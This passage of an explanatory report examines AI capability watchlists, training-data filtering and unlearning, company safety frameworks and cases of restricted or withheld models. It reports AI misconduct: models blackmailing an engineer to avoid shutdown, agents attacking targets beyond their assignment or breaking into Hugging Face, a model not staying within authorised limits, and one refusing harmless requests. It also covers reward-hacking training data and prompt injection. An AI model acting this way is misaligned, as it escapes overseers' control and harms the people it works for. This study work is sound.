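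Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison themselves with an older design, ESM-2. They trained filtered and unfiltered versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Both versions became better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew. On viral proteins, the filtered version improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered one, compared with 99 per cent on other proteins.

However, when the models had to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, filtering mostly hurt their performance on proteins from human viruses that were not among the pathogens of greatest concern. In the largest model, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss. A filter can therefore lower a model's average score on viruses without much lowering its score on the few that a watchlist would name.

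### Removing a subject after training

Filtering is little help to a developer that discovers a listed capability in a finished model, unless it is willing to retrain the model. The usual alternative is unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the weights so that the model does worse on a set of hazardous examples, while using harmless examples to preserve its other abilities. WMDP, published in 2024, was designed to measure hazardous knowledge and test ways of unlearning it.

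On ordinary tests, changing a finished model can look as effective as filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles how a model processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking suppressed weapons knowledge slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better on the harder test. Combining them gave better protection than either alone.

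Unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Roland and colleagues found that most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method, did not last. Rathi and Radford found filtering to be ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method. A good test result just after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that a developer has removed a listed capability.

Unlearning can also damage useful abilities close to the hazardous one. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmless and hazardous requests often use the same technical vocabulary. A model processes them similarly at first and separates them mainly in its deeper layers. Some methods protect general abilities, such as trivia or common programming tasks, but can still weaken the model's help with the harmless work closest to the hazard, such as developing a vaccine.

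### Removal built into training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to combine the durability of filtering with more control. They alternate ordinary training on filtered text with steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject. With medicine again standing in for a hazardous subject, the removal was more durable than with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also reduced the model's general ability, though less so in larger models.

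Roland and colleagues instead give the model a separate compartment for each sensitive subject. Training text about virology always updates the virology compartment but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in that compartment, which the developer can delete after training. They tried this on an 800-million-parameter model with compartments for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a compartment removed knowledge of its subject about as thoroughly as filtering had.

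One training run with four compartments allows 16 combinations of subjects, whereas filtering would take a separate run for each. The compartment method was also less affected by mistakes in sorting the data. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, so that the filter missed much of the sensitive text, the filtered models still learned as much about the sensitive subjects as an unfiltered model learns in the first 85 per cent of its training. For models with compartments, the figure was 60 per cent.

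With compartments, a developer could delete virology from the public version of a model and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory. A model that is instead trained to refuse requests still has the knowledge, and it may also refuse harmless requests. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research into compartments, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used them in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

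### Why hacking is harder to separate than weapons knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Much of the knowledge specific to biological weapons fits this description. Most customers never ask about it, and a model can write code or summarise a contract without it. But biologists need some of the same facts, and when Chen and colleagues made their filter too aggressive, the main loss was in chemistry and biology. Casper and colleagues say that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics within them, so a developer may have to remove useful knowledge beyond what the watchlist entry covers.

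Hacking has no such boundary, because a model needs the same understanding of a program to find a flaw as to repair it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of 430 tasks built from real software flaws, divides each task into three steps: explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept that shows the flaw is real (for example, by crashing the program), and writing an exploit that an attacker could use. Defenders need the first step and often the second. If a developer removed everything that teaches those two steps, the model would be worse at fixing software, but if it removed only texts about exploits, the model would still understand the flaw and know how to program.

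The overlap extends beyond finding flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs offensive skills with defensive ones: gathering intelligence on a target with monitoring threats to one's own systems, writing malware with writing security tools, and staying hidden with detecting intruders.

Roland and colleagues filled the cybersecurity compartment with research papers and measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could break into a computer, so their result doesn't establish that hacking can be separated from other capabilities. A model could become worse at predicting security papers and still find flaws through its general programming ability. Anthropic acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, and Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an open problem. For now, a developer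 that wants to act on a watchlist's cybersecurity entry will probably find it easier to restrict access than to remove the capability.

### Why deception can't simply be deleted

A behaviour such as deception is hard to leave out by filtering training data. Novels, histories, court reports and fraud warnings all describe people lying. A developer that removed them all would lose a large part of human writing, and its model might be worse at recognising scams. The model could still learn to mislead people if post-training rewarded answers that merely looked right.

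Experiments with toxic text suggest that filtering can backfire when it targets behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data and then gave the models safety training. Some of these models were easier to push into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers proposed that a model sometimes has to understand a harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to behaviours but not to precise scientific knowledge. Rathi and Radford's results fit that distinction, since their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

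Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about behaviours. They suggest removing from training data the AI research papers that describe effective ways for a model to scheme, deceive or sabotage, which might make models less able and less inclined to do these things. They have not tested this proposal, which is much narrower than removing every account of deception. Until someone does, developers have to discourage deception mainly in post-training and check the results with imperfect tests.

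### Safer designs for the same work

Replacement would avoid some of these difficulties, because the developer would start with the work customers want done and look for a safer way to do it. The most ambitious proposal is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Many developers are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions such as running programs. A Scientist AI would explain what it observes and answer questions, but would have no goals of its own. To keep it from acquiring goals, its developers would give it a training objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the world, or limit it to hypothetical questions. One intended use is to help researchers build more capable AI without relying on agents.

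This would do more to replace hazardous behaviour than hazardous knowledge. A system with no goals has no reason to deceive its users or escape their control, but its accurate answer about a dangerous virus could still help someone misuse the virus. Such a system also wouldn't suit customers who want an agent to do the work for them, which is what Reflection AI designed Beam for. The 2025 paper only proposes the system.

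Some existing AI systems are already narrow, such as protein models that can help a biologist but can't write malware or persuade a customer. But a narrow system may still be hazardous within its own subject. Maiwald and colleagues warn that specialised biology models could help someone design dangerous pathogens. Developers typically publish the weights of these models, which are small and therefore easier to train, share and modify than a frontier model. A developer that replaces a general model with a narrow one may remove many hazards but leave the most serious one.

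O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer running a model as a service could instead filter sensitive knowledge out of the model and put it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. The model could still do the useful work for them, because filtering limits what it knows but not its ability to use information from outside its training. For the same reason, filtering alone is not a complete defence.

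### What would a regrettable substitution look like?

The closest parallel to the switch from BPA to BPS would be a developer that filters virology out of its general model and then offers biologists a specialised model with the same dangerous ability. The general model would pass a test for the listed capability, but customers could still get that capability from the same company. The same could happen within one product if the developer combined a filtered model with tools that restored the missing capability.

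A safeguard can also be regrettable if it leads the developer to drop a better one. For example, a company might announce that it has filtered its model and then relax its checks on who may use it. If the filter missed too much, the public would be worse off. "Filtered" would then be as misleading as "BPA-free", because it describes only what the developer took out, whatever the model can still do.

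*Position* (2026) points out that governments and companies can also use filtering tools for censorship. Simple keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events from what a model learns, and classifiers can remove more abstract ideas and viewpoints. Someone who filters or manipulates public data may also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. The risk of censorship is a reason for developers to publish what they remove, at least by subject, though it doesn't make filtering out weapons knowledge a mistake.

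Some of these substitutions would be easier to detect if the watchlist named a harmful task instead of a subject. A tester would give the task to the whole product, including its tools and any specialised model that comes with it, so a developer couldn't pass just by showing that it had removed virology from the training data. This test would not detect censorship, because a model that fails every weapons task can still have gaps in its knowledge of history.

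## Have AI developers acted on lists so far?

Developers have tested for many of the capabilities on outside lists and restricted access to some of them, but have rarely given one up. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks that name the hazards they watch for in their own models. Most did so after governments asked them to, which is the best evidence so far that outsiders can change what developers do. When developers have withheld a model or removed a feature, they have usually done so after their own tests, an incident or public anger. Several companies have also weakened or dropped earlier promises.

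### How capability thresholds spread

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it considers hazardous and what it will do if a model acquires one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, four months after Shevlane and colleagues named their nine dangerous capabilities. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three.

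At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each company to setting thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explaining how it chose them, and deciding in advance what it will do when a model reaches one. If safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies had to publish all this in a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

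The text doesn't specify which capabilities the thresholds should cover. In effect, the two governments asked each company to write its own watchlist and promise to act on it. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

Thirteen of the 16 companies had no detailed framework when they signed. Seven of the 13 had published one by December 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four had published nothing of the kind (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI on its devices. Four more companies signed after the summit. Magic and NVIDIA published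 frameworks, but 01.AI and MiniMax did not. Including the three companies that had one when they signed, 12 of the 20 signatories had such a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that all three Chinese signatories are among the eight without one. One of them, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* but still had no framework in mid-2026.

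The timing suggests that the Seoul deadline mattered. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update in the same series as the 2026 report. But many companies were late or did only part of what they had promised. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It graded none of them above a B- and gave six an F.

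The prospect of regulation may also have played a part. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that companies can now comply with part of the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. A voluntary practice is therefore becoming a legal duty in some places, and companies that published frameworks in 2025 may have expected this.

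### What the frameworks cover

The entries in the frameworks look much like those on the outside lists. The table's counts are based on the summary in the latest edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include Cohere's malware entry under cyber offence and Microsoft's autonomy entry, which covers AI research, in two rows.

| Hazard | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
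|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyber offence | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, autonomy or misalignment | 5 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 |

This doesn't prove that the companies took their entries from outside lists, because developers' own staff helped write the list by Shevlane and colleagues, and the ideas may have come from inside the companies. The last row is more informative, because Shevlane and colleagues, the UK government and Karnofsky all listed persuasion or manipulation, yet only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA cover it. Being on several outside lists was evidently not enough to get a capability into most frameworks.

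In all 12 frameworks, the companies promise safeguards on how they release a model, and in 11 they promise to protect the weights from theft. Nine frameworks define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each hazard. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too. At either level, OpenAI can keep the capability if the safeguards are good enough. A developer that follows such a framework will therefore usually keep the capability and restrict access to it.

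Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54 per cent. The criteria are strict for a young field, and the scores reflect only what companies have written down.

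Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and that executives usually have the final say. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Outsiders will therefore often be unable to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

Companies' own reports don't settle whether developers have acted on lists. xAI told researchers that it had implemented most of its framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). Eight months later, reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Both could be true if the framework required very little.

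### What companies did after promising the White House

In 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. One commitment was to test models for a list of hazards that included help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber capabilities, self-replication, and bias. These commitments are the closest thing so far to a test of whether AI companies will act on an official list.

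*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

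The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI got 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple got 13.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models for hazards | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
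| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score overstates the industry's performance, because companies that make no sound or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent. The paper gives two figures for protecting weights because it gives the software company Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another. Both figures are low, though some companies may protect their weights well and prefer not to describe how.

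Of the 16 companies that had agreed to the White House's list, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for every hazard on it. This is a poor result for an official list, although some of the companies hardly develop models of their own and had little to test.

The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed what companies did. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies did anything they would not have done anyway. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for instance, but a company has to do that to sell a model. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The EPA's 33/50 Program had the same problem.

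### Restricting and withholding dangerous models

The thresholds had more visible consequences in 2026, when models became much better at hacking. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working exploits for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies judged such models too consequential to release without strong restrictions.

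Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend the model under export-control rules. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Anthropic had added the safeguards itself, but the government ordered the suspension, so the suspension isn't evidence of whether developers would act voluntarily.

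OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, is the clearest case of a company acting on its own threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

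OpenAI restricted Astra but still built it with the hacking capability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Anyone who obtained Astra's weights or got past its filters would therefore have a very capable hacking tool.

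OpenAI was also under pressure from an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It is hard to say how cautious the company would have been about Astra if its framework had been the only reason.

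OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, it shelved a public release planned for October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The problem was a behaviour that hardly any customer would want, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to fix it. OpenAI may also still release the model or a successor.

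In a rarer case, Anthropic accepted a clear financial loss. It lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal applied to particular uses and did not change the model's capabilities.

### Taking a product off the market

The clearest removals are older and involve narrow products. In June 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, three companies changed their policies on facial recognition within a few days. IBM told Congress it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software, and said it opposed using the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition service for a year, to give Congress time to pass rules, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not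 sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law.

Only IBM withdrew its facial recognition product. Amazon and Microsoft kept theirs but refused to sell it to the police, and other suppliers continued selling to them. Researchers and civil rights groups had warned for years that these systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, and their work gave the companies' critics good arguments. But the three companies made their decisions within days of each other, during nationwide protests, so the protests were probably the immediate cause.

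In June 2022, Microsoft came closer to the first step of substitution, which is giving something up. It announced that it would retire the features of its face analysis service that were meant to infer people's emotions and attributes such as gender and age. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using the features. Microsoft explained that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, that such inferences may not hold across regions and groups of people, and that the features raised privacy concerns. It kept some of the technology for an app that describes the world to blind people.

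Outside critics had made the same arguments about emotion recognition, and Microsoft may well have listened to them, but it presented the decision as a result of its own review under a new internal standard. Giving up emotion recognition was also easier than giving up most capabilities on an AI watchlist would be, because a company loses little by withdrawing a feature that may not work. Finding software flaws, by contrast, is valuable because models do it well.

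Evo 2 and ESM3-open were trained without certain viral data, but companies that sell general-purpose models have not given up anything comparable in their products.

### Promises that companies dropped

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google responded with a set of AI principles that included one of the first published lists of this kind. It named four kinds of application Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and anything contrary to international law and human rights.

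Google dropped its list of specific exclusions in February 2025, though it still promised to respect international law and human rights. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

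Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military applications, according to the Future of Life Institute. Each company had written its own ban and could withdraw it without anyone else's approval.

In April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its framework and removed persuasion from the hazards it tracks. It said the framework was for severe harms and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It planned to address persuasion through usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regularly reporting on malicious uses it has disrupted, so the company still gives the subject some attention. But its framework no longer has a threshold at which a model's persuasive ability would require safeguards before release.

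In February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its framework, which dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Stelling and colleagues say Anthropic published extensive reasoning with the change. The wider argument for flexibility, as they describe it, is that the field is too uncertain for rigid commitments and that such commitments can distort how a company assesses risk.

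Anthropic's earlier policy already contained a milder exception. If a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge that risk and urge the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in the third version of its framework, letting the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models, so its restraint also depends on what its rivals do.

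Some of the other changes are small but make a framework harder to enforce. Google DeepMind had set one threshold for automated AI research at a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers access to unredacted documents. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so.

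The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons. Anthropic did so, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. However, a company may weaken its public wording without changing what it does internally.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the retreat from promises to pause as a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute's overall grades, from C+ for Anthropic to F for Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, depend partly on that outlook. Mistral objected that the grades penalise companies that publish their models' weights. But the changes to the frameworks are documented,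 so readers can check them without accepting the grades.

### What prompted each decision?

The table sorts the cases by what the company did.

| Response | Case | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | White House commitments, 2023 | Government request, though some companies probably tested already |
| Setting thresholds | Frameworks published after Seoul | Government request with a deadline, and perhaps expected laws |
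| Restricting | Police use of Amazon's and Microsoft's facial recognition, 2020 | Public protest |
| Restricting | GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities, 2026 | OpenAI's own tests and threshold, soon after an incident |
| Withholding | Fable 5, 2026 | Government order |
| Withholding | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's own tests |
| Removing | IBM's facial recognition, 2020 | Public protest |
| Removing | Microsoft's emotion recognition, 2022 | Internal review, after outside criticism |

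None of these companies gave an outside watchlist as its reason, though the lists may have influenced them indirectly. OpenAI restricted Astra because OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cyber offence, and outside researchers had helped to make such thresholds normal. But OpenAI would have had good reason to worry about hacking even without a published list, and it can't be compared with a similar developer that never saw the lists, because there isn't one.

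The Seoul commitments offer slightly better evidence, because the number of companies with a framework can be compared before and after. Seven of 13 companies published one, so a specific request with a deadline seems to have worked for about half of them. The governments obtained documents in which the companies chose the hazards and thresholds themselves.

A stronger test would compare hazards instead of companies. Researchers could take capabilities that seemed equally dangerous in 2023, only some of which were on outside lists, and check which ones developers later tested for, restricted or gave up. The record on persuasion suggests that listing alone would have little effect. Persuasion was on several outside lists, but most companies never added it to their own, and OpenAI added it but later removed it.

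## Could publishing a list make matters worse?

A watchlist could do harm in five ways, given here from the strongest evidence to the weakest. It could make people trust a model that is dangerous in some unlisted way, give developers a reason not to test, reveal dangerous details, show rivals and governments what to build, or teach future models to misbehave. Researchers have studied the effect on future models most closely, and their results suggest that a short list is far too small to make them misbehave. A careful publisher can keep dangerous details off the list and reduce the risk of false assurance. Removing the incentive not to test is harder, because somebody outside the developer has to check.

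### False assurance

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's attempt to fix a published failure. In 2025, researchers reported that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional dilemma to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas, misbehaviour on the test fell from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the model also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent.

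But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on checks that differed from the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive this training. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect. Kutasov and colleagues nevertheless call such training risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

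*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later reported four other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A model could pass the blackmail test and still do any of these.

Any list will have gaps like this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use. Some dangers also depend on how customers use a model. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a report that attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. Tests before release could not have revealed these attacks.

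Still, buyers without a list know even less. The harm comes from treating "not on the list" as "safe", as shoppers did with "BPA-free". A publisher can make this mistake less likely by dating each edition and stating which hazards it did not consider. Testers can also keep some scenarios secret and change them regularly. Anthropic found the weakness in its own fix by using checks it had not trained the model to pass.

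### A reason not to test

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its new model has a listed capability, and that confirming this would cost it 50 in delays and lost customers. If nobody minds an untested model, testing has an expected cost of 20, plus the price of the tests, so the developer is better off not testing. If customers treat an untested model as though it had the capability, the developer loses the 50 even if it doesn't test. Testing gives it a 60 per cent chance of avoiding that loss, which is worth 30.

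Some evidence suggests that people avoid knowledge in this way. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments in which one player divides money with another. When the consequences were uncertain, players used the uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. These players were individuals, though, and companies may behave differently because they have lawyers and investors to consider. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers in safety-critical fields have an incentive to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep them. DuPont fits that argument because it concealed what it knew about PFAS, but it had not avoided finding out.

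*The Watchtower Imperative* claims that AI developers design their tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch, not to find as many failures as possible. This is an inference from their commercial incentives, and developers don't always follow them. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

A publisher can help by recording "not tested" as a separate result that looks no better than a positive one. However, a developer could then run an easy test just to escape that label, so the publisher would also have to set a minimum standard for tests or accept only results from outsiders. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested legal protection for companies that report problems, which would make a bad result less damaging to them, but only a government can offer that protection.

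*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a related choice, whether outside evaluators who work inside a developer should publish their findings. If they keep the findings private, developers may be more willing to let them in, but the public can't press for fixes. One compromise would let the developer block publication of the findings but not of the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers would still know that an assessment had taken place and that the developer had chosen not to share the results.

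### How much detail to print

A precise entry is easier to test, but may also help an attacker. The table gives three possible versions of a cybersecurity entry.

| Version of the entry | Use to a tester | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber offence" | Little, since two testers could reach opposite conclusions | None |
| "Finds previously unknown flaws in widely used software without human help" | Enough to design a test | Very little |
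| The same, with the target programs, prompts and tools that produced the best results | Enough to repeat the test exactly | Instructions for getting the ability out of a model |

A public list needs only the second version, and the publisher can give the rest to testers it trusts. *The Singapore Consensus* makes a similar distinction. It describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as being in everyone's interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. Participants at the risk-modelling workshop also wanted general findings to be public and detailed scenarios reserved for trusted technical bodies.

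The same applies to safeguards. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a developer that describes its monitoring reassures outsiders but may reveal where the monitoring is weak.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers had weaponised 42 per cent of exploited software flaws before public disclosure. Secrecy did not protect the victims in those cases, though it may have delayed attacks in the other 58 per cent.

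Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people have strategic reasons to raise plausible fears about gaming and trade secrets. Nobody would admit to wanting secrecy to hide careless or biased work. So when a developer says that a test result is too dangerous to publish, a trusted outsider should be able to see the result.

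### Telling a government first

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, Joe O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a private way to report the most sensitive findings. They call a capability "dual-use" if it poses a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, though only some of these capabilities can also help defenders. A developer or independent researcher who found one would report it to a coordinator, ideally in the US government. Before the finding became public, the coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies able to respond. For example, if a developer discovered before release that its model was very good at hacking, it could work with the government to use that skill to protect critical infrastructure.

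The proposal adapts a practice from software security, where researchers tell a company about a flaw before they tell the public. Early warning provides extra time only if hostile groups either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. If a developer publishes such a model's weights, those groups can get it.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies to report too much for fear of liability if they stay silent, which could overwhelm the coordinator, or to report too little because they are unsure whether the law would protect them. A public watchlist could therefore support private reporting by supplying clearer definitions. The proposal aimed to improve a reporting system created by an executive order that President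 Trump revoked in January 2025, so it would now need a new legal basis.

Private reports can't replace a public list, because customers never see them. A government might also want a hacking capability for itself. One possible response in the proposal is for the United States to signal credibly that it does not intend to weaponise a capability against others, but a foreign government would have trouble checking this.

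### Lists as targets

Competitors and governments could also learn from a list which capabilities are worth building. The risk is greater if the list comes with a benchmark. Developers now train models partly by letting them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever works. They could train a model this way on a public set of automatically scored hacking tasks, but not on a brief description such as "finds software flaws".

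The evidence that warnings have led people to do what they warned against is mostly anecdotal. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, an online discussion, includes a suggestion that an essay about destructive competition influenced several leading AI companies. Even if it did, the companies might have competed just as hard without it.

The strongest counter-argument is that these capabilities are already widely known. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues drew their list from capabilities that developers had tested or planned to test, that governments had named, or that Shevlane and colleagues had discussed. Developers also have commercial reasons to want several of them, such as automated AI research, and did not need a list to think of them.

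Listing a new danger could make matters worse. *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends limiting public discussion of threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or particularly catastrophic, and sharing the rest. Novelty is a more useful test than severity. Biological weapons are catastrophic, but they are already on most lists, so leaving them off another would conceal nothing. A publisher can check whether a capability has already been discussed publicly and report it privately if it hasn't.

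Naming the models that have a capability is riskier than naming only the capability. ChemSec does the equivalent for chemicals by naming the producers of those it lists. Customers need this information to avoid those models, but a thief could also use it to decide whose weights to steal. For a model with exceptional hacking skills, a publisher could wait to name it until the developer had secured the weights.

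### What models learn from descriptions of AI

A language model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people might learn to predict that AI systems will deceive, and then do so itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They have tested it in three experiments by adding text about misbehaving AI to a model's training data, measuring the text in tokens (words or fragments of words).

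| Experiment | Text added | Effect on closely related tests | Later or broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* | 150 million tokens | Misbehaviour rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent in the largest model | Realistic further training removed the worst effects |
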